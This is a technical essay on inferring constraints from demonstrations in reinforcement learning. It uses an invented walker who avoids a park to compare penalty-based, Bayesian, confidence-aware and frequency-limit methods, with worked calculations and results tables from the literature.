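The learner assigns the same probability of a ban to someone who crosses the park every other day as to someone who would never cross it. With the cut-off of 0.6, it would report a ban for any penalty above about 2.2 minutes, yet a walker with that penalty still crosses on 86% of days.

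The probability falls again at the bottom of the table because a very large penalty also increases the spread with which it is compared in the formula. This happens because there are only two routes. In a larger environment where most transitions carry no penalty, the spread grows more slowly and the probability keeps rising, although it levels off below 1. If one transition in ten carries the same penalty, the probability never exceeds about 98%, however large the penalty.

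The 27% floor also affects the false-positive rates that Glazier and colleagues report for soft constraints. They count a false positive when an option has no true penalty and its estimated probability exceeds the true one by more than a chosen margin. They calculate the "true" probability with the same formula, so it is 0.27 for an unpenalised option. With their best margin, 0.2, the learner can penalise a harmless option by up to almost 0.9 standard deviations without registering a false positive. Their finding that the learner almost never adds nonexistent constraints therefore applies only to penalties larger than this.

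### A number in place of the ban

Anwar and colleagues took a different route to a number between 0 and 1. They wanted to infer hard constraints for robots with continuous positions and speeds, where a program can't go through the possible bans one by one as Scobee and Sastry's does. They therefore replaced the allowed-or-forbidden indicator in the likelihood with their neural network's value $z$ for each state and action, and they multiplied these values along the trajectory:

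$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\beta R(\tau)} \prod_t z(s_t,a_t).$$

(They write this number as $\zeta$, the same letter that Glazier and colleagues use for theirs, but the scales run in opposite directions. A $\zeta$ near 1 means "forbidden" in MESC-IRL and "allowed" here.)

With a choice precision of one, the weight of a trajectory whose values multiply to $z$ is

$$e^{R(\tau)}\,z = e^{R(\tau)+\ln z} = e^{R(\tau)-(-\ln z)}.$$

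Multiplying the weight by $z$ is therefore the same as subtracting a cost of $-\ln z$ from the reward (or $-\ln z / \beta$ if the choice precision $\beta$ isn't 1). A $z$ of 1 gives a cost of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 minutes, 0.1 gives 2.3 minutes, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3 minutes. Only a $z$ of exactly 0 is a ban, and the network's output layer can't produce 0.

For the park, suppose the detour has a value of 1. The model predicts crossings on 2% of days when

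$$\frac{z\,e^{-10}}{z\,e^{-10}+e^{-14}} = 0.02, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\frac{2}{98}\,e^{-4}\approx 0.00037.$$

The value 0.00037 is the MESC-IRL penalty on another scale, since $-\ln 0.00037$ is 7.89. It multiplies the odds of crossing, lowering them from 55 to 1 in favour to 49 to 1 against. It does not mean that there is a 0.04% chance that the park is allowed, or that the park is open on 0.04% of days. If the walker had no objection to the park and stayed out only because it was shut, it would have to be open on about 2% of days to explain the record.

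Training works like fitting penalties. It adjusts $\ln z$, and the adjustments cancel out once the policy behaves like the demonstrator. Another term pulls the values of $z$ towards 1 so that the network forbids no more than is needed to explain the demonstrations.

But the equivalence with a penalty no longer holds when Anwar and colleagues train the policy, because they use $1-z$ as a cost and require its average to stay below a very small limit. (The limit can't be zero, because the network never outputs exactly 1 and no policy would qualify.) An option with a value of 0.04 then has a cost of 0.96, and one with a value of 0.0004 has an almost identical cost of 0.9996, although the corresponding penalties are 3.2 and 7.8 minutes. The policy update therefore treats the output as nearly binary, while the constraint update treats it as a matter of degree. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained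 Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two forms are equivalent only if every value is exactly 0 or 1.

One of Anwar and colleagues' comparison methods avoids this mismatch by adding $\ln z$ directly to the reward. They tested this method and their own on two simulated robots that had to stay out of an area behind them, and on a track where an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping back and forth over one reward tile than by completing laps. Both methods matched the expert's performance on these tasks, as expected if the factor and the cost are equivalent, at least while the task stays the same.

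*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* raises two objections to judging a whole trajectory by the product of its steps' values. First, the trajectory cost is one minus this product, so a single unfamiliar step can bring the cost close to its maximum, after which the agent has little reason to return to safety. Second, a large reward can lead the agent to take steps with values of around 0.5. Such a step is supposedly as likely to be unsafe as safe, but the logarithm of 0.5 gives a penalty of only 0.69 units of reward.

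### Belief in a ban and the size of a cost

A real probability that the park is forbidden would express an observer's uncertainty about a fact. Suppose the observer considers two possibilities, that the park is permanently closed to the walker or that the walker has no objection to crossing it, and gives each a probability of 50%. The walker is certain to take the detour if the park is closed, but has only a 1.8% chance of taking it if the park is open. After one detour, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a ban to 98.2%, and after three it is 99.9994%. If the walker then deliberately crosses the park, the probability drops to zero and later detours cannot raise it, because a permanent ban would have made that crossing impossible.

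The same event does not rule out a graded cost, because a graded cost already allows for some violations. As with the walker's penalty, each further crossing only lowers the cost's estimated size.

The contrast is this sharp only if the world is deterministic and the crossing was a choice. If the walker obeys a ban but wanders into the park by mistake on 1% of days, the recorded sequence of 98 detours and two crossings has a probability of about $3.7\times10^{-5}$, compared with about $5.5\times10^{-5}$ under the best-fitting penalty. The record is only 1.5 times as probable under the penalty as under the ban with mistakes, so two crossings in 100 walks barely favour either explanation.

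The probability of a ban also depends on the alternatives that the observer considers. Three detours made the ban look almost certain because the only alternative was a walker who didn't mind the park. If the alternative is instead a walker for whom crossing carries a penalty of 10 minutes, that walker would cross on about 0.25% of days. Even 100 detours without a crossing would then raise the probability of a ban only from 50% to 56%. A high probability of a ban therefore means little unless we know that the model included strong dislike as an alternative and gave it a reasonable prior probability.

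### Distributions over constraints

Bayesian methods apply this kind of reasoning to many possible constraints at once. They use the demonstrations to update a prior distribution into a posterior that gives more weight to the constraints that explain the demonstrations better. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues classify a 2022 method by Papadimitriou and co-workers as Bayesian, and object that such methods usually return the average constraint, which discards information about how uncertain the learner was.

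A later method keeps two questions separate. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, give each feature a yes-or-no variable for whether it is a constraint and a separate weight for the size of the penalty. The reward is

$$r(s) = (w_n + c\circ w_p)\cdot\phi(s),$$

where $w_n$ holds the known nominal weights, $w_p$ the penalty weights (negative numbers here) and $c$ the yes-or-no variables. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a feature with $c=0$ has no penalty whatever its weight.

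The method learns from demonstrations of varying quality. A person sorts them into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and also indicates how far apart the groups are. The second piece of information is necessary because an ordinary ranking shows which of two trajectories is better but not by how much. The program then searches for combinations of $c$ and $w_p$ that fit the groups:

1. Pick a feature at random.
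2. Either flip its yes-or-no variable or change its penalty by a small random amount.
3. Calculate how well the new combination explains the ranking.
4. Accept the change if the fit improves. If it gets worse, accept the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one.
5. Repeat, and at the end return the best combination found.

In the first test, a simulated point moves towards a goal past two regions. The penalty is 10 for entering the orange region and 100 for entering the red one. The program has to infer both penalties from three groups of demonstrations.

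The share of accepted samples with $c=1$ estimates the probability that a feature is a constraint. But Papadimitriou and Brown assume that all constraints are soft, so this is only the probability that the feature carries some penalty. It would be close to 100% for the walker's park even if the walker minded the park only a little. The separate variable is useful because it lets the learner assign substantial probability to a penalty of exactly zero. It still doesn't distinguish a prohibition from a dislike, since the orange and red regions both count as constraints. The data also can't fully separate $c$ from the weight, because a feature with $c=1$ and a tiny weight produces almost the same ranking as one with $c=0$.

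Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represented uncertainty about $z$ with a method called VICRL (variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning). Its neural network outputs a distribution over $z$ for each state and action, instead of the single value that Anwar and colleagues' network outputs. VICRL uses a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, has a shape set by two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and has a mean of $a/(a+b)$. The exact posterior is too complicated to compute, so VICRL uses variational inference to look for beta distributions that make the demonstrations likely while staying close to a prior.

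A beta distribution can express how much the learner knows. With $a=b=5$ the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.15, while with $a=b=50$ the mean is the same and the standard deviation is 0.05. The second distribution describes a learner that is quite sure the value is near 0.5. This makes sense only if $z$ is a matter of degree, because a learner that was certain about a fixed ban would have a value of 0 or 1.

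Liu and colleagues first define $z$ as the probability that an action is safe, meaning within the range of demonstrated behaviour, and later as the extent to which an action should be allowed. The second definition fits the mathematics better, because $z$ multiplies the trajectory's weight in the likelihood, as it does for Anwar and colleagues. VICRL therefore estimates a cost of $-\ln z$ and the uncertainty about it.

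### Choosing a level of confidence

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues give the most concrete interpretation of $z$, as the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe. Their example is a human driver's lane change. The true fraction might be 80%, but the learner's estimate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of demonstrations. The method therefore uses separate numbers for how acceptable a trajectory is and how certain that estimate is.

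The user chooses a confidence level $c$, such as 90%. The learner then uses a cautious estimate $z^*$, the highest fraction for which

$$P(z \ge z^*) \ge c.$$

A beta distribution describes the learner's uncertainty here too, with $a-1$ and $b-1$ acting as counts of evidence for and against the trajectory. With no evidence, the cautious estimate at 90% confidence is 0.10. It rises to 0.81 after ten pieces of evidence in favour and none against, and to 0.98 after a hundred. With the same ten pieces of evidence, raising the confidence level to 99% lowers the estimate to 0.66. The constraint therefore loosens with more demonstrations and tightens with a higher confidence level, whereas the logistic formula in MESC-IRL does not adjust for either.

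A user can apply the same idea to decide whether to collect more demonstrations. The user sets a minimum reward and a confidence level, which is the desired probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. If the policy trained under the cautious constraint earns less than the minimum reward, the user adds demonstrations, and the learner can then infer a looser constraint at the same confidence level.

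This promise depends on the counts, which a neural network has to estimate. The network compares a trajectory with every demonstration and outputs fractional amounts of evidence for and against, without anyone being asked what they consider safe. The cautious estimate then replaces $z$ in the usual likelihood, so the estimate for the park would again have to be about 0.00037 to reproduce the walker's two crossings. Taken literally, this means that fewer than four people in 10,000 would consider a walk through the park safe, but the 100 walks contain no evidence for that.

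### The 2022 benchmark

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested constraint inference on environments and demonstrations they had made themselves, which made the methods hard to compare. Liu and colleagues built a shared set of tests. Five use simulated robots that must not move past a certain position. In most of these, the robot could earn more reward by going past it, so the constraint affects how it should behave. Two more tests simulate motorway driving in 3,041 scenarios reconstructed from recordings of German traffic. One limits the car to 40 metres per second, and the other requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

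The demonstrations don't come from human drivers, because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers followed. Liu and colleagues instead trained expert agents that knew the constraints, and they discarded every run that broke one. They then measured how often the learner's policy violated the true constraint and how much reward it collected before any violation. These are the percentages of runs with a violation, from 100 test runs:

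| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker robot | Swimmer | Motorway speed | Motorway distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that separates expert from learner | 47 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 84 | 33 | 33 |
| $\ln z$ added to the reward | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 42 | 14 | 19 |
| Single value $z$ (Anwar and colleagues) | 40 | 0 | 73 | 19 | 88 | 31 | 41 |
| Distribution over $z$ (VICRL) | 0 | 2 | 39 | 7 | 59 | 24 | 31 |

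VICRL broke fewer constraints than the single-value method in six of the seven tests and earned the highest reward of all four methods in four. Liu and colleagues attribute this to VICRL's caution, since the agent has to satisfy all the constraints that the learner draws from the distribution. No method was best in every test. The method that adds $\ln z$ to the reward had the fewest violations on the motorway, but its average reward in the motorway speed test was about −19, while the other methods scored close to zero. It also violated the constraint in every pendulum run.

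Neither measure checks whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things given a 70% chance of being forbidden are forbidden about 70% of the time. An overcautious learner can have a low violation rate even if its probabilities are far off. All the true constraints in the benchmark were also hard, so it can't test whether a method would mistake a place the expert merely dislikes for a forbidden one.

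One experiment comes closer to the walker's two crossings. Liu and colleagues made the experts take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. All the methods got worse as the share rose. Performance declined most for the two that rely on distinguishing the expert from the learner, which are the classifier and the method that adds $\ln z$ to the reward. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, although its performance also dropped considerably at 80%. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have rejected a ban after one such violation, so replacing the indicator with a graded value clearly helps with noisy data. But the experts broke the rule by accident, not because they had more to gain from doing so, and a method that handles accidents well may still give wrong results when the exceptions are deliberate.

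A second experiment added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods still worked with moderate noise, and some noise even reduced violations for the classifier and the single-value method because they inferred stricter constraints.

### Safety as resemblance to the demonstrations

Two more recent methods use probabilities of safety without estimating a set of constraints. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step that records whether the agent satisfies the constraints. This builds on a common device in reinforcement learning that treats $e^{r}$ as the probability that a step with reward $r$ is optimal. The natural counterpart for a cost $C$ would be $e^{-C}$, which equals 1 when the cost is zero and matches the conversion between factors and costs above. The printed formula is $1-e^{C}$,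 which can't be right as it stands because it gives a step with zero cost a probability of zero and a step with positive cost a negative probability.

The mistake doesn't affect their algorithm, because the term cancels when they apply Bayes' rule. The weight of a step is then $e^{r}$ times how often the demonstrator takes it, so the remaining number between 0 and 1 measures how common the step is in the demonstrations. Taken literally, this weight counts the reward twice, since the demonstrator's habits already reflect it. The walker crosses on 2% of days, and multiplying those odds by another $e^{4}$ for the minutes saved would predict crossings on 53% of days. In practice, Papadopoulos and Vouros prevent this by limiting how far the learner's policy may depart from the demonstrations.

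SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trains a classifier to distinguish states in the demonstrations from states that the learner has visited. The classifier's output $d$ is an estimate of the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones. The algorithm uses it twice, so that a step with reward $r$ is worth

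$$d\,r + (1-d)\ln d.$$

The agent receives almost the full reward in a familiar state and mostly the penalty $\ln d$ in an unfamiliar one. Because the penalty applies to each state separately, the agent benefits as soon as it returns to a familiar state.

The output depends on the learner's behaviour as well as the demonstrator's. With equal numbers of examples from each, an ideal classifier would output the demonstrator's frequency divided by the sum of the two frequencies. A learner that still crosses the park on 98% of days would get a value of about 0.02 for it. Once the learner crossed as rarely as the walker, the value computed from its new walks would be 0.5, even though the walker's attitude to the park hadn't changed. SafeQIL slows this drift by keeping earlier experience in the comparison. A low value means the learner goes somewhere much more often than the demonstrator. The place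 may be forbidden, disliked or just out of the demonstrator's way.

The tests of SafeQIL used human demonstrations, which is rare in this literature. People steered simulated vehicles by keyboard in four tasks and produced 40 demonstrations for each, all without any safety cost. The average cost per run was as follows, where the single-value method has a range because it ran with two sets of parameters:

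| Task | No constraint | Single value $z$ | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 49 | 43–63 | 63 | 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 34–178 | 5 | 29 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 146–222 | 35 | 70 |
| Push an object | 245 | 179–203 | 56 | 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL at circling and pressing buttons, but its reward was far lower in the button and pushing tasks. In the first task, VICRL incurred a higher cost than an agent that had learned no constraint. Each method had only three training runs, so some of these averages are very uncertain. SafeQIL's cost of 70, for example, has a standard deviation of 73. SafeQIL also earned negative rewards in the last two tasks, where the human demonstrators averaged 14.1 and 7.5 without breaking any constraints.

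## Limits on how often a cost may be exceeded

The walker stayed out of the park on 98 of 100 days. An engineer could turn that record into a rule that the walker must stay out on at least 98% of days. Safety requirements often take this form. Gaurav finds such requirements in work on motorway merging, robots that share space with pedestrians, water supply and power grids, and remarks that researchers seldom learn them from demonstrations. The 2025 thesis offers an algorithm for doing so.

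Gaurav writes the frequency limit in terms of $\delta$, the share of trajectories that must comply, whereas the formula in the opening section used the share allowed to exceed the limit:

$$P(c(\tau) \le \alpha) \ge \delta.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the limit becomes a hard constraint. The share $\delta$ is unrelated to the confidence level that Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use, which concerns the learner's uncertainty.

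Suppose the walker's cost is 1 for crossing the park and 0 for taking the detour, and the cost limit is one half. The average cost then equals the share of days with a crossing, so requiring the walker to stay within the limit on at least 98% of days is the same as limiting the average cost to 0.02. The two requirements differ only when violations vary in size. Neither depends on how much time a crossing saves. A walker who wants to save time and obeys the 98% requirement crosses on 2% of days, whether crossing saves 4 minutes or 40. A walker who instead has a penalty of 7.89 minutes for crossing would cross almost every day if it saved 40.

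### Using a stricter average limit

A learner can enforce a frequency limit indirectly, by keeping the average cost below $(1-\delta)\alpha$. Suppose costs are never negative and $\alpha$ is above zero. Any trajectory that exceeds the limit costs more than $\alpha$, so such trajectories alone contribute at least $\alpha\,P(c(\tau)>\alpha)$ to the average. Therefore

$$\alpha\,P(c(\tau)>\alpha) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[c(\tau)] \;\le\; (1-\delta)\,\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(c(\tau)>\alpha)\le 1-\delta.$$

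Gaurav credits the first step to Chebyshev, though most textbooks call it Markov's inequality.

In the energy example from the opening section, an average of 0.3 units guarantees that at least 90% of trips stay within 3 units, but this requirement is far stricter than necessary. Someone who uses 2 units on every trip never exceeds 3, yet their average is almost seven times the 0.3 allowed. The bound is close to exact only if most trips use no energy and the rest use just over 3 units.

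This shortcut is attractive because it works with existing software. A learner can use the average-cost method of Gaurav and colleagues with a smaller limit. The method alternates between training a policy within the limit and adjusting the costs.

Gaurav shows where the shortcut fails, using a seven-by-seven grid in which the start area overlaps the forbidden area. Each step in a forbidden cell costs 1 and the limit is 0.99, so a single step inside is a violation. At least 60% of runs must avoid a violation. The shortcut lowers the limit from 0.99 to $0.4 \times 0.99 = 0.396$.

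Suppose 30% of the demonstrator's runs start inside the forbidden area and need two steps to get out, while the other 70% never enter it. The demonstrator meets the 60% requirement, but its average cost is 0.6, well above the limit of 0.396. The learner assumes the demonstrator respects the limit, so it has to lower the cost of some forbidden cells until the average is within it. The resulting map is wrong because the learner treats violations the demonstrator could not avoid as evidence that those cells cost less.

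On this grid, the average-cost method failed to recover the constraint at the reduced limit, but a method that directly used the 60% requirement succeeded. The evidence is a set of maps averaged over five training runs, without error figures.

### Learning the frequency limit directly

The direct method has the same alternating structure, but both steps use the share of compliant runs in place of the average cost:

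1. Using the current cost function, train a policy to earn as much nominal reward as possible while staying within $\alpha$ in at least a share $\delta$ of runs. Add it to the policies from earlier rounds.
2. Adjust the cost function so that a mixture of these policies exceeds $\alpha$ as often as possible, while the demonstrations still stay within it in at least a share $\delta$ of cases. Policies that behave least like the demonstrator get the most weight in the mixture.
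3. Stop if the newest policy visits states about as often as the demonstrator does. Otherwise go back to step 1, up to a fixed number of rounds.

To improve the policy or the cost function, the program needs to know how a small change would affect the share of compliant runs. That share is an average of yes-or-no answers, which give no guidance about small changes. If the limit is 3, reducing a run's cost from 5 to 4.9 is progress, but the answer is still no. Gaurav therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a smooth curve:

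$$h(c) = \frac12 - \frac{c-\alpha}{2\sqrt{(c-\alpha)^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

The curve is close to 1 for costs well below the limit, one half at the limit and close to 0 well above it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the drop sharper. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a run that exceeds the limit by one unit counts as 0.0025 of a compliant run, and the slope there is about 0.005. A logistic curve with the same steepness at the limit would have a slope there about 120,000 times smaller. The program follows the slope, so with a logistic curve it would learn almost nothing from such a run.

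Gaurav also presents a proof that the alternation ends with the demonstrator's own behaviour, provided there are finitely many policies and each step finds the exact optimum. The proof has a gap because it relies on a cost function that makes every trajectory cost slightly more than $\alpha$. Step 2 rules out that function, since the demonstrator would also break the limit every time. Using the demonstrator's true cost function instead repairs the argument, apart from ties in reward between policies. Any policy that earns more than an optimal demonstrator must break the true limit too often, because otherwise the demonstrator would have used it.

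The repair works only if the learner has the correct $\delta$. Suppose someone sets it to 0.95 for the walker, who crosses on 2% of days. The learner's best policy crosses on 5% of days, and no cost function can exclude that policy without also excluding the walker. The learner would therefore cross more than twice as often as the walker.

### What the chosen share does to the result

Gaurav lists the need to choose $\delta$ in advance as a limitation. The demonstrations narrow this choice only a little. Even if we already know that the walker avoids the park, 98 detours in 100 days are compatible with a true detour rate anywhere from about 93% to 99.8%.

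An appendix to the thesis tests $\delta$ values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on one set of demonstrations, in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. As $\delta$ rose, making the requirement stricter, the learner assigned low costs to more of the track. Because the demonstrations are fixed, the learner can make more of them comply only by lowering the cost of the places they visited. The agent's behaviour remained similar to the demonstrator's, so several combinations of cost function and required share could explain much the same behaviour.

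The same thing happened with about 100 recordings of German motorway traffic, where the learner inferred which combinations of speed and distance to the car in front were unacceptable. The unacceptable region overlapped with the recorded driving at $\delta = 0.5$ but not at $\delta = 0.9$. The drivers were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the designer's setting. Nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so it is impossible to say which setting came closer to it.

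### A limit on the worst outcomes

A frequency limit ignores how far a violation goes beyond the threshold. The earlier set of nine trips at 3 units and one at 100 would still meet its 90% limit if the 100-unit trip used 1,000 instead. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, account for the size of bad outcomes by limiting the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst trajectories. The worst tenth of the original ten trips is the single 100-unit trip, so that average is 100.

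The method addresses two kinds of uncertainty. To handle randomness in the world, a neural network estimates the whole distribution of future costs from each state, and the learner uses it to keep the average cost of the worst cases within the limit. To make up for the shortage of demonstrations, a generative model produces extra trajectories, some resembling the demonstrator's and others the learner's, so that the cost function has to extrapolate to fewer unfamiliar states.

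Xu and Liu tested the method on three grids where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own. When this happened on 1% of steps, the agent violated the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 53%, 33% and 63% for the single-value method of Anwar and colleagues. Random actions can explain only some of the new method's violations. With random actions on 0.1% of steps, its violation rates were still 9%, 7% and 38%, although a 20-step route would include a random action only about 2% of the time. Most of those violations must have come from mistakes in the learned costs or the policy.

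A separate experiment tested only the first part by giving the agents the true constraint. In most cases, an agent that limited the average of its worst quarter of outcomes had fewer violations than one that limited the average of all its outcomes, though it was sometimes too cautious to earn much reward. On a grid, the risk-sensitive agent also stayed farther from forbidden cells than a standard agent. A demonstrator may leave a similar margin, and a learner that ignores random movements could mistake it for part of the forbidden area.

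Gaurav compared this method with the direct method and the average-cost shortcut. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned cost function, then the share of runs within the limit, both averaged over five training runs.

| Task and required share | Shortcut | Direct method | Risk-sensitive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid without overlap, 60% | 0.08; 86% | 0.07; 72% | 0.37; 0% |
| Cart and pole, 70% | 0.33; 95% | 0.17; 71% | 0.59; 100% |
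| Ant, 70% | 0.02; 85% | 0.13; 72% | 0.22; 0% |
| Half-cheetah, 50% | 0.16; 72% | 0.08; 61% | 0.31; 0% |

The shortcut was more cautious than required on every task, as expected from the proof. The direct method stayed closer to the required share and had the lowest error on three tasks, but its advantage was very small on the grid without overlap. The shortcut's failure on the other grid therefore seems to depend on the awkward starts. On the ant task, though, the shortcut found a much more accurate cost function.

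Gaurav reports that the final policies of the direct method and the shortcut always satisfied the frequency limit. This is true of the averages, but it cannot be true of every training run, because the direct method's 72% on the ant task has a spread of 32 percentage points over five runs. The spread could not be that large if all five runs were at or above 70%.

These shares also refer to the learned cost function, so an agent can comply perfectly with a rule that it has learned wrongly. The risk-sensitive method achieved 100% compliance on the cart-and-pole task with the least accurate cost function in the table. If the true costs are all 0 or 1, its error was more than twice the 0.25 that would result from guessing one half everywhere.

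The comparison puts Xu and Liu's method at a disadvantage because Gaurav ran it with a frequency limit. Xu and Liu had designed and tested it for the average of the worst outcomes, and they state that they had not studied its performance with other risk measures. Gaurav suggests this mismatch as a possible reason for the poor results, so the table is weak evidence against the original method.

### Forced, accidental and deliberate violations

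An agent on the grid with overlapping areas may be in a forbidden cell because it started there or because it cut through the area to save time. If movement on the grid is unreliable, it may also have chosen a safe move that failed and sent it the wrong way.

A frequency limit counts violations the same way whatever their cause. Suppose that in 100 runs one demonstrator starts inside the area 25 times, slips into it 5 times and takes a shortcut through it 10 times. Another always starts outside, never slips and takes the shortcut 40 times. Both comply in 60 runs and meet the 60% requirement, although the second chooses to enter the area four times as often. The risk measure that Xu and Liu use also combines these causes, because it depends on a trajectory's total probability, the product of the probabilities of the start, the agent's choices and the resulting movements.

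Limiting how often runs may exceed a cost can encourage deliberate violations. If 25% of runs start inside the area and 40% may exceed the cost limit of 0.99, an agent that maximizes only nominal reward will use the remaining 15% for shortcuts through the area. A run that starts inside exceeds the cost limit on its first step, and further steps there make no difference, so the agent can continue through the area if that is the shortest way to the goal. Under an average limit, each additional step still counts, so leaving sooner helps the agent stay within the limit.

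A learner that knows how movement works can distinguish some avoidable violations from forced ones. It does not know the forbidden area in advance, but for any candidate area it can calculate the minimum number of steps an agent needs to get out from each starting cell. If the minimum is two and the demonstrator takes four without slipping, two of those steps were avoidable. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues defines a hard constraint as a limit equal to the lowest cost of any trajectory. On this grid that cost is zero, which is impossible for runs that start inside the forbidden area. Calculating the lowest cost separately for each starting cell would excuse forced violations while still forbidding avoidable ones.

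Slips are easy to identify if the record includes the intended action. For example, an agent that chose to move down but moved right has slipped. If the record contains only positions, the learner can still estimate how many slips to expect. Suppose 10% of moves fail, spread evenly over the seven other directions, and the demonstrator takes four steps along the edge of the forbidden area. At each step, three of the eight neighbouring cells are forbidden, so the chance of slipping into one is $\frac{3}{7}\times 10\% \approx 4.3\%$. Over four steps, the chance of at least one such slip is about 16%. Slips would therefore explain about 16 entries in 100 such runs. If there were 40 entries, about 24 would need another explanation.

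But the demonstrator's choice to walk along the edge is also evidence about the size of the penalty. If a route two steps longer would have removed the risk, the demonstrator accepted a 16% chance of entering the area to save two steps. If the demonstrator plans almost perfectly, the penalty is at most about 12 steps per entry. Methods based on maximum causal entropy can use this kind of evidence.

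Gaurav tested unreliable movement only with the average-cost method, on the grid without overlap. The error in the cost function was 0.02 when 10% of moves failed, 0.03 at 30% and 0.08 at 50%. A failure rate of 10% gave slightly better results than perfectly reliable movement, which Gaurav attributes to the wider range of states visited. The experiment did not include deliberate violations, so it can't show whether the learner would distinguish them from accidental ones.

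Knowing how movement works does not help with mistakes in the choice itself. The walker starts outside the park every day, and nothing on the way can push anyone through the gate, so the two crossings were the walker's own actions. But the record does not show whether the walker was in a hurry or not paying attention.

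## Which observations separate dislike from prohibition

The walker's two crossings and 98 detours all come from days on which the park saved the same four minutes. More days of that kind would measure the crossing rate more precisely, but telling a dislike from a rule takes other conditions, such as a larger saving or a blocked detour. (The park is an invented case. Its numbers are arithmetic from the choice model, and no study measured them.)

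### A record without crossings

Take first a walker who made the detour on all 100 days. The best-fitting penalty for that record is infinite, which amounts to a ban, but many finite penalties fit almost as well. To see which ones remain, keep every penalty that gives an unbroken run of 100 detours at least a 5% chance. If the walker crosses with probability $p$ on each day, the condition is

$$(1-p)^{100} \ge 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le 2.95\%.$$

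With a choice precision of one per minute, the crossing probability drops to 2.95% when the penalty reaches $4+\ln(0.9705/0.0295) = 7.49$ minutes. A ban passes this 95% test, and so does every penalty above about 7.5 minutes. The record is 97% as probable under a 12-minute penalty as under a ban, so it only slightly favours the ban over a penalty of that size.

Watching for longer hardly helps. For $N$ detours in a row at stakes $s$ and choice precision $\beta$, the smallest penalty that passes is roughly

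$$s + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N}{3}.$$

After 1,000 detours the lower bound is 9.8 minutes, and after 10,000 detours, or more than 27 years of daily walks, it is 12.1 minutes. Each tenfold increase in detours adds only 2.3 minutes to the lower bound, and no number of detours gives an upper bound.

If a walker keeps going round the park, each extra minute that crossing it would save raises the lower bound on the penalty by one minute. Suppose a flood lengthens the detour to 40 minutes for one day, so that crossing would save 30, and the walker still goes round. That single detour rules out every penalty below about 27 minutes, a far higher bound than 10,000 ordinary walks can establish.

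Five such days would suggest that the penalty is probably above 30 minutes, whatever the choice precision. If the penalty were 30 minutes or less, the walker would be at least as likely to cross as not when crossing saves 30 minutes, and five detours in a row would have a probability of at most about 3%. If 30 minutes is the largest saving that anyone cares about, a penalty above that has much the same practical consequences as a prohibition.

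### Strong aversion or careful choice

The bound of 7.5 minutes depends on an assumed choice precision of one per minute. If the precision is unknown, even the record with two crossings doesn't determine a penalty, because a crossing rate of 2% fixes only a product:

$$\beta\,(\lambda - 4) = \ln 49 \approx 3.89.$$

A walker who nearly always picks the better route needs only a small aversion to stay out of the park on 98% of days. A careless walker needs a much larger one. All the walkers in this table cross on 2% of days when the stakes are 4 minutes:

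| Choice precision (per minute) | Penalty (minutes) | Crossings at stakes of 8 minutes | Crossings at stakes of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 7.89 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 13% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 42.9 | 3% | 22% |

A modest increase in the stakes, from 4 to 8 minutes, separates these walkers well. Frequencies at two levels of stakes give two equations in two unknowns, so the observer can solve for both the penalty and the precision.

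Choices that have nothing to do with the park can also reveal the precision. Suppose the walker sometimes chooses between two ordinary streets, one 2 minutes longer than the other. A walker with a precision of one takes the longer street on about 12% of days, and a walker with a precision of 0.1 takes it on about 45%. The observer has to assume that the walker is equally careful in both kinds of choice, but someone may pay no attention to which of two dull streets they take and a great deal to whether they walk past a "keep out" sign.

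### A park that is sometimes closed

All these calculations treat the park as permanently open, so that only its price is in doubt. But the gate may be locked on some days, or a rule may admit the walker only on certain occasions. The economist Charles Manski set out a two-stage model of choice in 1977 that covers such cases, and Bierlaire, Hurtubia and Flötteröd (2009), in *An analysis of the implicit choice set generation*, use it as their benchmark for models of travel. Some set of options $C$ is available to the chooser, who then picks from that set according to taste:

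$$P(i) = \sum_{C} P(i \mid C)\,P(C).$$

Only two sets matter for the walker: the detour alone, and the detour together with the park. If the park is open with probability $a$, the walker crosses with probability

$$P(\text{park}) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-\beta(s-\lambda)}}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ represents dislike. The closed days represent prohibition, because no saving gets the walker through the gate on those days.

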